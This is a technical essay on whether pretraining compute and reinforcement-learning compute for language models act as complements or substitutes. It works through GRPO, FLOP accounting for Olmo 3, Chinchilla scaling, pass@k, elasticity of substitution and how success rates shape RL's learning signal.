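# Pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute: complements or substitutes?

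## The two training stages and how their compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now train such models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A shorter step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually comes between the two and trains the model on worked examples.

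Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) run on the same kind of chips and draw on the same budget. For years this hardly mattered because, as Wolfe recounts in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, developers put most of their compute into pretraining and treated later training as work on style and behaviour needing little compute. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and whose scores rose smoothly as OpenAI put more compute into RL. Developers now have to decide where to put extra compute, and the right choice depends on how the two kinds of compute combine.

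### One problem through every stage

The standard way to count the positive divisors of 360 is to factor it as 2^3 × 3^2 × 5, add one to each exponent, and multiply the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

During pretraining, this problem might appear on a web page with the solution written underneath. After "360 =", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the token actually on the page slightly more probable. Training repeats this at every position on the page and across trillions of tokens of other text, such as recipes, court judgments and source code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI; the version with 32 billion parameters was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main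 pretraining run. Given the question about 360, a base model may well produce a solution, but it may also continue with question 2 of the exam, because exam papers are among the texts it learned to predict.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions paired with full solutions and trains the model to predict the tokens of each solution given the question. The learning rule is still next-token prediction, but the data now consist of the behaviour the developer wants, so the model learns to respond to a question about divisors, for example, with working and an answer. Olmo 3 has a further step here, preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

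In RL, the developer gives the model the question but no solution, and the model writes several attempts, or rollouts. Suppose it writes eight, of which two reach the correct answer, 24, and six are wrong, most of them because they multiply the exponents, 3 × 2 × 1, to get 6 without first adding one to each. A simple program, which has the correct answer from the developer, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is 24 and 0 if it isn't.

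The most common way of turning those rewards into learning, at least in published work, is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs in a loop:

1. Sample a group of attempts at the same question.
2. Score each attempt.
3. Compare each score with the group's average. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
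4. Update the parameters so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less so.

In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. A clipping rule limits how much the update can gain from changing any one token's probability. The original form of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken right after SFT. Many recent recipes, including those in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop this penalty.

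The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second network of roughly the model's own size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead and so saves the cost of training that network. *DeepSeekMath* took 64 attempts per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. (The rewards there came from a learned scoring model. Checkable answers became the norm later.)

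If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, although the attempts took as much compute to generate as any others. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, a network multiplies by each of its parameters once and adds the product to a running sum. A forward pass through N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, 4N. Pretraining on T tokens thus takes about

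C = 6NT

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes the same compute per token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and each total was within 10 percent of this estimate.

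RL has to produce its text before it can train on it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a study of chess-playing language models, count the cost of GRPO per rollout token as follows:

| Operation | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Generate the rollout | 2N |
| Run the reference model over it | 2N |
| Update the model | 6N |
| Total | 10N |
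| Total without a reference model | 8N |

Olmo 3 illustrates both calculations. Its main pretraining run used 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of the same model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during RL. At 8N FLOPs per token, that is 8 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9), or about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly half a percent of the pretraining figure. Including a reference model would raise the RL total to 6.0 × 10^21 FLOPs.

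The RL total is small even though RL uses a lot of compute per problem. Pretraining this model on a 300-token web page about the divisors of 360 takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOPs. Eight RL attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long (close to the average that Morrison and colleagues report), take about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, some 350 times as much.

The formula also undercounts the compute used on long attempts. Part of a language model's work is relating each token to all the earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. Neither 6N nor 8N includes it. The omission is minor for pretraining passages of ordinary length, but it matters more for Olmo 3's longest rollouts, which ran to 32,768 tokens.

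### Why equal FLOPs can differ in time and money

Olmo 3's RL used half a percent of the FLOPs but took far more than half a percent of the machine time. In the right-hand column below, the hours and energy include preference tuning, which Morrison and colleagues group with RL, while the FLOPs are for RL alone, using the 8N count.

| | Pretraining | After SFT | After SFT, relative to pretraining |
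|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.5% |
| GPU-hours | about 1,050,000 | about 97,000 | 9% |
| Data-centre energy | 1,423 MWh | 98 MWh | 7% |

The later training therefore used about twenty times as many GPU-hours per FLOP. Preference tuning accounts for only a little of the gap, since generating rollouts alone used 87 percent of the energy in the right-hand column.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the hardware can process thousands of positions at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. When a model generates text, however, each token has to wait for the one before it. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Memory speed therefore limits the speed of generation, and as *EfficientRollout* (2026) notes, much of the chip's computing power can go unused.

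Uneven lengths also leave processors idle, because in a simple set-up the update cannot start until the last attempt has ended. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a batch of 512 attempts, 80 percent finished within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5 percent could run to the limit. It reports that rollouts take up to 70 percent of training time when attempts may reach 16,000 tokens, although generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOPs on the 8N count. *TAILROLL* (2026) found a similar share with a 14-billion-parameter model and the same length limit, where rollouts took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each training step.

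Better engineering can recover some of this idle time. Zhang and colleagues cut the idle share from 74 percent to under 6 percent by sorting attempts by length as they finish. Olmo 3's training ran generation and updates in parallel, but the GPUs doing the updates still spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. A figure in hours therefore depends on how efficient the software is as well as on the amount of training.

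Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and that everything after took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million. Experiments before the final runs add far more GPU-hours, and they make up a larger share of the total in the later stages. Morrison and colleagues report that development took 68.5 percent of all GPU-hours for pretraining and 91 to 93 percent for RL.

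A model's RL share, meaning RL compute divided by total training compute, needs to be stated with its unit. For Olmo 3, it is about half a percent in FLOPs but close to 8 percent in GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues choose FLOPs because hours also depend on the peculiarities of the system that ran the training. FLOPs are the better unit for studying how the two stages combine, but a developer dividing up an actual budget has to convert back into hours, which makes RL's share considerably larger.

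### Measuring what the compute buys

Researchers judge pretraining by the model's loss on text it has not trained on. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, then training a model called Chinchilla, fitted a formula for this loss to more than 400 training runs:

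L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of pretraining tokens (T in the FLOP count). E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

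The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens, and halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters. No amount of data removes the size penalty, so a growing budget has to go into both more data and more parameters, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

Later checks have supported the formula's shape more than its constants. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted a reconstruction of the data and found the published E and β significantly off. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but the ratio of 20 held when they reran the analysis under each interpretation.

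Loss is a poor direct measure of whether a model can solve a problem, and RL does not train models to reduce it. RL performance is usually measured by pass rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice p is unknown, and plugging an estimate of it into that expression gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) sets out the usual remedy. Generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

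pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct attempts out of eight at the divisor problem, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The naive expression gives 0.68.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have different pass@k. Suppose one model solves every problem in a test half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with eight attempts per problem the first reaches 99.6 percent and the second stays at 50. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring how many of the problems it can solve at all. A training stage may improve one without the other.

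A developer that doubles its compute could use the extra for more pretraining, which would lower the loss at the diminishing rate that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, or for more reinforcement learning rollouts on its existing base model. Which stage should get the extra compute, and does the answer depend on how much the other stage has already had?

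## What it means for the two kinds of compute to be complements or substitutes

In economics, a production function gives the output for every combination of inputs. For a farmer using two kinds of fertilizer, the output is the yield. Each fertilizer raises it, but the value of one may depend on how much of the other is already in the soil. For a language model, the inputs are P, the compute used for pretraining, and C, the compute used for RL (C no longer means the total in C = 6NT). The output is the model's capability, F(P, C). Treating P as a single number assumes that the developer always divides it between parameters and tokens in the same way, for instance at the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

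### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

An isoquant is the set of all combinations of P and C that reach the same capability. If a model with long pretraining and little RL performs as well as one with shorter pretraining and a lot of RL, the two lie on the same isoquant. Macmillan's *The Firm’s Cost-Minimization Problem* explains that isoquants for higher output lie further from the origin, and that they can't cross, because the combination of inputs where they met would then produce two different outputs. They usually bow towards the origin, since a mix of inputs tends to produce more than a lot of one and very little of the other.

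The slope of an isoquant is the rate at which one input replaces the other. It equals F_P/F_C, where F_P is the capability gained from one more unit of pretraining compute and F_C is the capability gained from one more unit of RL compute. If a FLOP of pretraining adds twice as much capability as a FLOP of RL, a developer who uses one less pretraining FLOP needs two more RL FLOPs to keep capability the same.

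The elasticity of substitution, σ, compares the change in the input ratio with the change in this rate as one moves along the isoquant:

σ = d ln(C/P) / d ln(F_P/F_C)

*Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) defines the elasticity, σ, through prices. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1 percent, a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio in which it uses them by σ percent. Suppose better software makes RL 10 percent cheaper relative to pretraining. A developer aiming for a fixed capability would raise the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, C/P, by about 5 percent if σ is 0.5 and by about 20 percent if σ is 2. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Economic models of AI progress use the same convention. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, with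 σ between 0 and 1.

In general σ differs from point to point. Bergstrom recounts that Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow worked out in 1961 which production functions have the same σ everywhere. Apart from a constant factor and an exponent on the whole expression, they have the form

F(P, C) = (λP^ρ + (1 − λ)C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and ρ can be any number up to 1. Three cases have names: fixed proportions, Cobb–Douglas and perfect substitutes. The table below sets λ at one half and adds the case ρ = −1, which is the harmonic mean. The last two columns give the capability at 100 and 1,000 units of pretraining compute, with RL compute held at 1 unit.

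| Case | ρ | σ | Capability | P = 100, C = 1 | P = 1,000, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | towards −∞ | 0 | min(P, C) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 2/(1/P + 1/C) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Cobb–Douglas | towards 0 | 1 | √(PC) | 10 | 31.6 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | ∞ | (P + C)/2 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

With fixed proportions, the isoquants are L-shaped, and extra pretraining adds nothing until RL increases too. With the harmonic mean, extra pretraining always adds something, but the scarce input still limits capability. With one unit of RL, capability never exceeds 2, however much pretraining the developer adds. Cobb–Douglas has no such limit, although each further unit of pretraining adds less than the last. With perfect substitutes, the isoquants are straight, and a developer could drop the more expensive input.

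These forms are useful only when both stages have already had some compute. A base model with no RL can still solve problems, yet the first three rows give zero capability when C is zero. RL without pretraining performs much worse than the last row implies. Shen and colleagues point out that it is not yet practical for language models, because a randomly initialized model almost never earns a reward.

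### The interaction and the three readings

Published results usually come as benchmark scores. Over moderate ranges, these tend to rise by a constant amount each time compute grows by a constant factor. Toby Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* (2025) reads this pattern off the chart that OpenAI released with o1, in which a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. A simple formula with this property, which also lets the two stages affect each other, is

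S = a ln P + b ln C + d ln P ln C

A rise of one in ln P means about 2.7 times as much pretraining compute. Such a rise adds r_P points to the score, and the same rise in ln C adds r_C points, where

r_P = a + d ln C

r_C = b + d ln P

The interaction, d, is how much the gain from a given increase in RL compute changes when ln P rises by one. It can be positive, zero or negative, and each case corresponds to a different interpretation of how the stages combine. For example, suppose that at some starting point r_P is 5 points and r_C is 3.

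| Reading | Interaction | Gain from 2.7 times the RL compute, at the start | The same gain after 2.7 times the pretraining | σ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | d = 1 | 3 points | 4 points | 0.8 |
| Additive | d = 0 | 3 points | 3 points | 1 |
| Substitutive | d = −1 | 3 points | 2 points | 1.33 |

On the multiplicative reading, RL improves a better base model more. On the additive reading, it improves every base model by the same amount. On the substitutive reading, it improves a better base model less, because pretraining has already taught the model part of what RL would have.

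The elasticities in the last column follow from the formula for S. Take a small step along an isoquant, towards less pretraining and more RL, and let ε be a very small number.

1. One more unit of compute adds F_P = r_P/P in pretraining and F_C = r_C/C in RL, so F_P/F_C = (r_P/r_C) × (C/P).
2. To keep the score constant, the loss from pretraining must equal the gain from RL. A step in which ln P falls by r_C × ε and ln C rises by r_P × ε does this.
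3. In that step, ln(C/P) rises by (r_P + r_C) × ε.
4. The extra RL raises r_P by d × r_P × ε, so ln r_P rises by d × ε. The lost pretraining lowers r_C by d × r_C × ε, so ln r_C falls by d × ε.
5. Adding these changes, ln(F_P/F_C) rises by (r_P + r_C + 2d) × ε.

Dividing the change in step 3 by the change in step 5 gives

σ = (r_P + r_C) / (r_P + r_C + 2d)

If d is zero, the elasticity is one. A positive d makes the denominator larger than the numerator, so the elasticity is below one and the inputs are complements. A negative d has the opposite effect, so they are substitutes. Both returns can be positive in all three cases. On the reading of the table that makes them substitutes, more RL still improves the better base model, by 2 points instead of 3.

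There is a limit to how negative the interaction d can be. With returns of 5 and 3 points, the denominator of the elasticity formula reaches zero at d = −4, where the inputs are locally perfect substitutes. Below −4, the isoquants are concave to the origin, so a mix does worse than concentrating compute on one stage, and the elasticity formula no longer gives a meaningful value. A formula with a negative d also breaks down if P grows far enough, because r_C turns negative.

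The units of compute make no difference here if the conversion between them is constant. Counting RL in GPU-hours instead of FLOPs multiplies C by a constant, which adds a constant to ln C. The coefficient a changes to offset this, but d, r_P, r_C and σ at any given recipe stay the same. A commenter on Ord's essay similarly notes that if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same effect, the curve of score against log compute would shift sideways without becoming flatter.

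The choice of unit affects the estimated elasticity when the conversion between units is not constant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI firms to estimate the elasticity between two other inputs, research compute and researchers' labour. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured as a raw quantity, which makes the two highly substitutable. When compute is measured in frontier-scale experiments, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the elasticity of inputs used in fixed proportions. The same problem arises for RL if attempts grow longer during training, because ten times as many training steps then take more than ten times the FLOPs.

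### One curve, two names

The words "additive" and "multiplicative" cause a good deal of confusion, because researchers also use them for something else. Take the additive reading, with returns of 5 and 3 points:

S = 5 ln P + 3 ln C = 8 ln(P^0.625 × C^0.375)

The quantity in the last bracket is a form of effective compute, a single number that summarizes both stages. One author may call the relationship additive because the two contributions to the score add when it is plotted against log compute, while another may call it multiplicative because the two inputs multiply in the effective compute. Both are describing the same Cobb–Douglas function, with the same isoquants and an elasticity of substitution of one.

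The second author could also correctly say that an extra unit of RL compute adds more effective compute when pretraining is larger, since this is true of any product. The multiplicative reading is the stronger claim that the *score* gained from a tenfold increase in RL compute also grows with pretraining.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The effects of these two factors add on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools many benchmarks, but multiply in e^ECI, the paper's measure of capability. The paper derives an elasticity of about 6.5 from Epoch's estimates, so a tenfold increase in either factor adds about 15 points to the index, which multiplies e^ECI by about e^15. The paper also cites evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at frontier scale than at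 small scale. If so, a single efficiency factor for models of every size is too simple.

The same ambiguity affects the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match an improvement made in another way. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies this measure to reasoning training by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. If reasoning training were worth, say, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on every base model, it would raise every model's score by the same amount, r_P × ln 10. This is the additive reading, although calling the gain a "multiplier" suggests the multiplicative one.

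Raising RL compute from C₀ to C₁ on a base model with pretraining compute P has a compute-equivalent gain m given by

ln m = (b + d ln P) / (a + d ln C₀) × ln(C₁/C₀)

P appears on the right-hand side only if d is not zero. The multiplier grows as the base model improves if the interaction is positive, and shrinks if it is negative.

Ord offers a rule of thumb of this sort, an educated guess that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take about a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. That is six orders of magnitude against two, so a is three times b and effective compute is proportional to P × C^(1/3). Using one exchange rate for all base models assumes the additive reading. The o1 and o3 curves behind the estimate can't test that assumption because they don't come from an experiment that varied the base model.

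### How the score scale can reverse the interaction

Suppose a developer trains a weak and a strong base model, and gives each of them either a little RL or a lot. Medical researchers who test two treatments at once face the same kind of comparison, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the interaction in such a trial as

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

Here p₀₀ and p₀₁ are the weak base model's scores with a little RL and a lot of RL, and p₁₀ and p₁₁ are the strong base model's scores with the same two amounts. The expression equals the gain from extra RL on the strong base model minus the gain on the weak one.

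In the invented results below, extra RL raises the weak model's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent and the strong model's from 80 to 95. Each row shows the same results on a different scale. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The last row shows the negative logarithm of the error rate, so higher is still better.

| Score scale | Weak base | Gain | Strong base | Gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
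| Accuracy, percent | 50 → 80 | 30 | 80 → 95 | 15 | −15 |
| Log-odds | 0 → 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 → 2.94 | 1.56 | +0.17 |
| Minus log error | 0.69 → 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 → 3.00 | 1.39 | +0.47 |

RL adds half as much accuracy to the better base model, which suggests that the two kinds of compute are substitutes. But RL leaves the weak model with two fifths of its errors and the strong model with only a quarter, which suggests a multiplicative relationship. The opposite reversal is also possible. On a harder benchmark, RL might raise a weak model's accuracy from 2 to 10 percent and a strong one's from 20 to 40. The strong model's gain is then 12 points larger in accuracy but 0.71 smaller in log-odds.

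The isoquants are the same in every row. The weak model with a lot of RL and the strong model with a little both score 80 percent, and rescaling keeps them equal. University of Oslo's *Elasticities as differentials; the elasticity of substitution* sets as an exercise the general result that the elasticity is the same for g(F) as for F whenever g is an increasing function. This holds because rescaling multiplies F_P and F_C by the same number, g′(F), which cancels in their ratio. For the same reason, the best way to divide a budget doesn't depend on the score scale, although claims that RL "gains more" on one model than another do depend on it.

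Changing the scale can't remove the problem entirely. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, they will interact in differences or in ratios. With no interaction in differences, p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and with none in ratios, p₁₁ × p₀₀ = p₁₀ × p₀₁. Both can hold only if (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, which means at least one factor has no effect on its own.

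Some scale will usually remove the interaction, however. In the table, giving accuracies of 50, 80 and 95 percent the values 0, 1 and 2 makes both gains equal to one. The formula for S has a similar property, because multiplying r_P by r_C gives ab + dS, and therefore

ln(ab + dS) = ln(a + d ln C) + ln(b + d ln P)

When d and both returns are positive, the left side rises whenever S does, so it is a valid rescaling of the score. On this new scale, the contributions of P and C add, and the interaction is zero. The elasticity is unchanged and still below one. But each successive tenfold increase in compute now adds less than the last, whereas in the original formula each added a constant amount.

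Diminishing returns can thus lower the elasticity, as a positive interaction does. An RL curve that flattens at high compute makes the two inputs more complementary, even if it flattens the same way on every base model. The sign of the interaction determines whether σ is above or below one only if the score is otherwise linear in log compute.

Shen and colleagues encountered the scale problem in their chess experiments. They fitted a law in which each tenfold increase in RL compute raises pass@1 by more for models pretrained on more tokens, a positive interaction. The fit used puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the stronger models had nearly perfect scores, which compressed their measured gains. They treat this result as a local trend that holds where scores are not saturated.

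*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (2026) addresses a similar question, whether two drugs reinforce each other. It recommends log-odds as the default scale for bounded outcomes, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. Log-odds are also a sensible default for benchmark accuracy because they leave room for gains near 0 and 100 percent, but there is no particular reason to think they are the true scale of capability.

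An interaction remains under every rescaling if one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect, because rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026), a study of how genes and environments combine, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. The chess results on pass@16 may show such a reversal. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model but left it nearly flat for larger ones and sometimes lowered it slightly. If those small declines are real, RL and model size interact negatively on pass@16 whatever the scale.

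Switching from pass@1 to pass@16 can change how the models rank, and therefore change the isoquants, whereas converting pass@1 to log-odds leaves both the same. The two stages may be complements for one capability and substitutes for another, so a claim about them needs to name the capability.

### What data would settle the matter

The most direct test compares how much RL compute it takes to reach the same score at three levels of pretraining compute, each ten times the last. Suppose the best base model needs 1 unit of RL compute and the middle one needs 10. If the weakest needs 100, each tenfold cut in pretraining takes a tenfold increase in RL to offset, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one. If it needs 1,000, pretraining is getting harder to replace, and the two are complements over that range. If it needs only 30, they are substitutes. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the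 isoquant is a straight line when σ is one, bows towards the origin when σ is lower and bows away from it when σ is higher.

This test doesn't depend on the score scale, but it needs a full grid of runs. The University of Kentucky's *Production with Two Inputs* builds its isoquants from a table like those from fertilizer trials, in which plots receive different amounts of both inputs. The equivalent here is a set of base models with different amounts of pretraining, each trained with the same RL recipe and tested at many points during RL. The RL runs on weaker base models have to be long enough for their scores to overlap with those of the stronger ones, because otherwise no two runs share an isoquant.

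Four runs, like those in the table of invented results, can't separate the readings without further assumptions. A study of one base model can't either, however long its RL run, because it doesn't show how the gains would change with a different base model. Released models are hard to use because their developers choose both amounts of compute together and often change the data and algorithms too, which can bias estimates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges the same kind of bias in its estimates from firms' choices. Controlled grids avoid this bias but are expensive. Shen and colleagues used small chess models because sweeping both kinds of compute on frontier language models would have cost too much.

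## Why a better base model changes what reinforcement learning can teach

What RL can teach a model depends on how often the base model already succeeds, which pretraining largely determines. If the base model never solves a problem, RL has no successful attempt to reinforce, and if it always solves the problem, RL has nothing to correct. More pretraining should therefore make RL compute more useful on problems the model rarely solves and less useful on problems it already solves most of the time.

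### When a group of attempts teaches anything

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, G independent attempts all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. GRPO learns from neither kind of group, so a group is informative with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Bay and Yearick (2026) also derive the size of the update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For a group of G attempts, c of them correct, it is √(c(G − c))/G multiplied by a term for how much the correct and wrong attempts differ. The first factor is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts are correct. The table shows the results of both formulas for groups of eight. Its last column is the average of the first factor, with uninformative groups counted as zero.

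| Success rate p | Informative groups | Attempts per informative group | Average update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 | 0.03 |

Suppose RL samples rollouts in groups of eight and learns only from informative groups, those with both successes and failures. If extra pretraining raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1 to 10 percent, about seven times as many groups are informative for the same number of rollouts. RL then gains more on the better base model, which favours the view that pretraining and RL compute are complements. If extra pretraining instead raises the success rate on an easier problem from 50 to 90 percent, the share of informative groups falls from 99 to 57 percent. RL then gains less, which favours the view that they are substitutes.

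The switch happens at 50 percent whether gains are measured in accuracy or log-odds. In Bay and Yearick's simplest case, each problem has a single parameter, the log-odds of solving it, and the last column is proportional to the log-odds gained per training step. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this into a gain in accuracy, and both gains peak at a success rate of 50 percent.

Real training sets contain both problems that a model rarely solves and problems that it nearly always solves. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. On average, 44 percent of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight attempts, and 17 percent would give none with groups of 64. In 64 attempts, the model never solved 4.0 percent of the problems and always solved 7.2 percent. Bay and Yearick treat these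 problems as uninformative at any group size, which is a little too strict, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 percent would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

Whether pretraining and RL compute are complements or substitutes therefore depends partly on which problems the developer chooses. On a fixed set, RL trains the model towards solving more and more of the problems every time, and a stronger base model gets there sooner. The developer can then switch to harder problems, where the stronger model again has a mixture of successes and failures. If each base model trains on problems it solves about half the time, the weak and strong models get equally informative groups of attempts, although they learn to solve different things.

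### What the count leaves out

An informative group can still reinforce faulty reasoning. With one success in eight attempts, GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the attempts succeed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this large weight applies even if the model succeeded by luck. An attempt at the divisor problem that reached 24 by wrongly computing 4! would earn the full reward. Lucky answers are likely to make up a larger share of a weak model's successes, so counting informative groups may understate the benefit of a better model.

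The model can still change after an uninformative group. If training penalizes drift from a reference model, that penalty still acts, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes, and pulls the model back towards where it started.

The signal is also missing partly because of how GRPO scores attempts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) studies a run with groups of two, in which 57.5 percent of problems showed no success at the start. A version of GRPO that subtracts the group average gained only 2.9 percentage points over the base model. Larger groups worked much better, and so did scoring attempts against a fixed reference, so that a failure counts as −1 even if every attempt fails. But a group of failures can still only push the model away from what it tried, because it contains no correct attempt to copy.

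Another remedy is to discard uninformative groups and sample more problems until the batch is full. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, does this. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 one-parameter problems, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Discarding groups takes more compute when the signal is weak. In the third column of the table, a model with a 1 percent success rate needs about seven times as many rollouts per informative group as one with a 10 percent rate.

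Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, model performance had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This could mean these failures slow learning, but weaker models would fail on more problems in any case.

### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks earn a reward only if a whole chain of steps is right. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a task of T steps with probability

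p = q^T

On a task with T steps (not tokens), a 1 percent relative improvement in step accuracy raises the chance of a reward by about T percent, so small differences between base models become large on long tasks. In the following invented example, the task has ten steps, and each tenfold cut in pretraining compute lowers step accuracy by 20 percentage points.

| Pretraining compute | Step accuracy | Chance of completing the task | Informative groups of eight | Attempts per success |
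|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 35% | 97% | 3 |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 20% | 35 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,024 |

These figures allow a rough version of the isoquant test if we assume that the RL compute needed to reach a given score is proportional to the number of attempts per success. This is approximately true in the one-parameter case when success is rare, because the log-odds then grow in proportion to p. Offsetting the first tenfold cut in pretraining takes about 12 times as much RL compute, and offsetting the next takes about 29 times as much. Pretraining becomes harder to replace as it gets scarcer, so the two inputs are complements.

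This result depends on how step accuracy falls. If each cut multiplied step accuracy by the same factor, from 90 to 70 to 54 percent, offsetting each cut would take the same multiple of RL compute, and the elasticity would be one. The result also assumes that steps are independent, but a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish a long task with a probability higher than q^T.

### A model with all three stages

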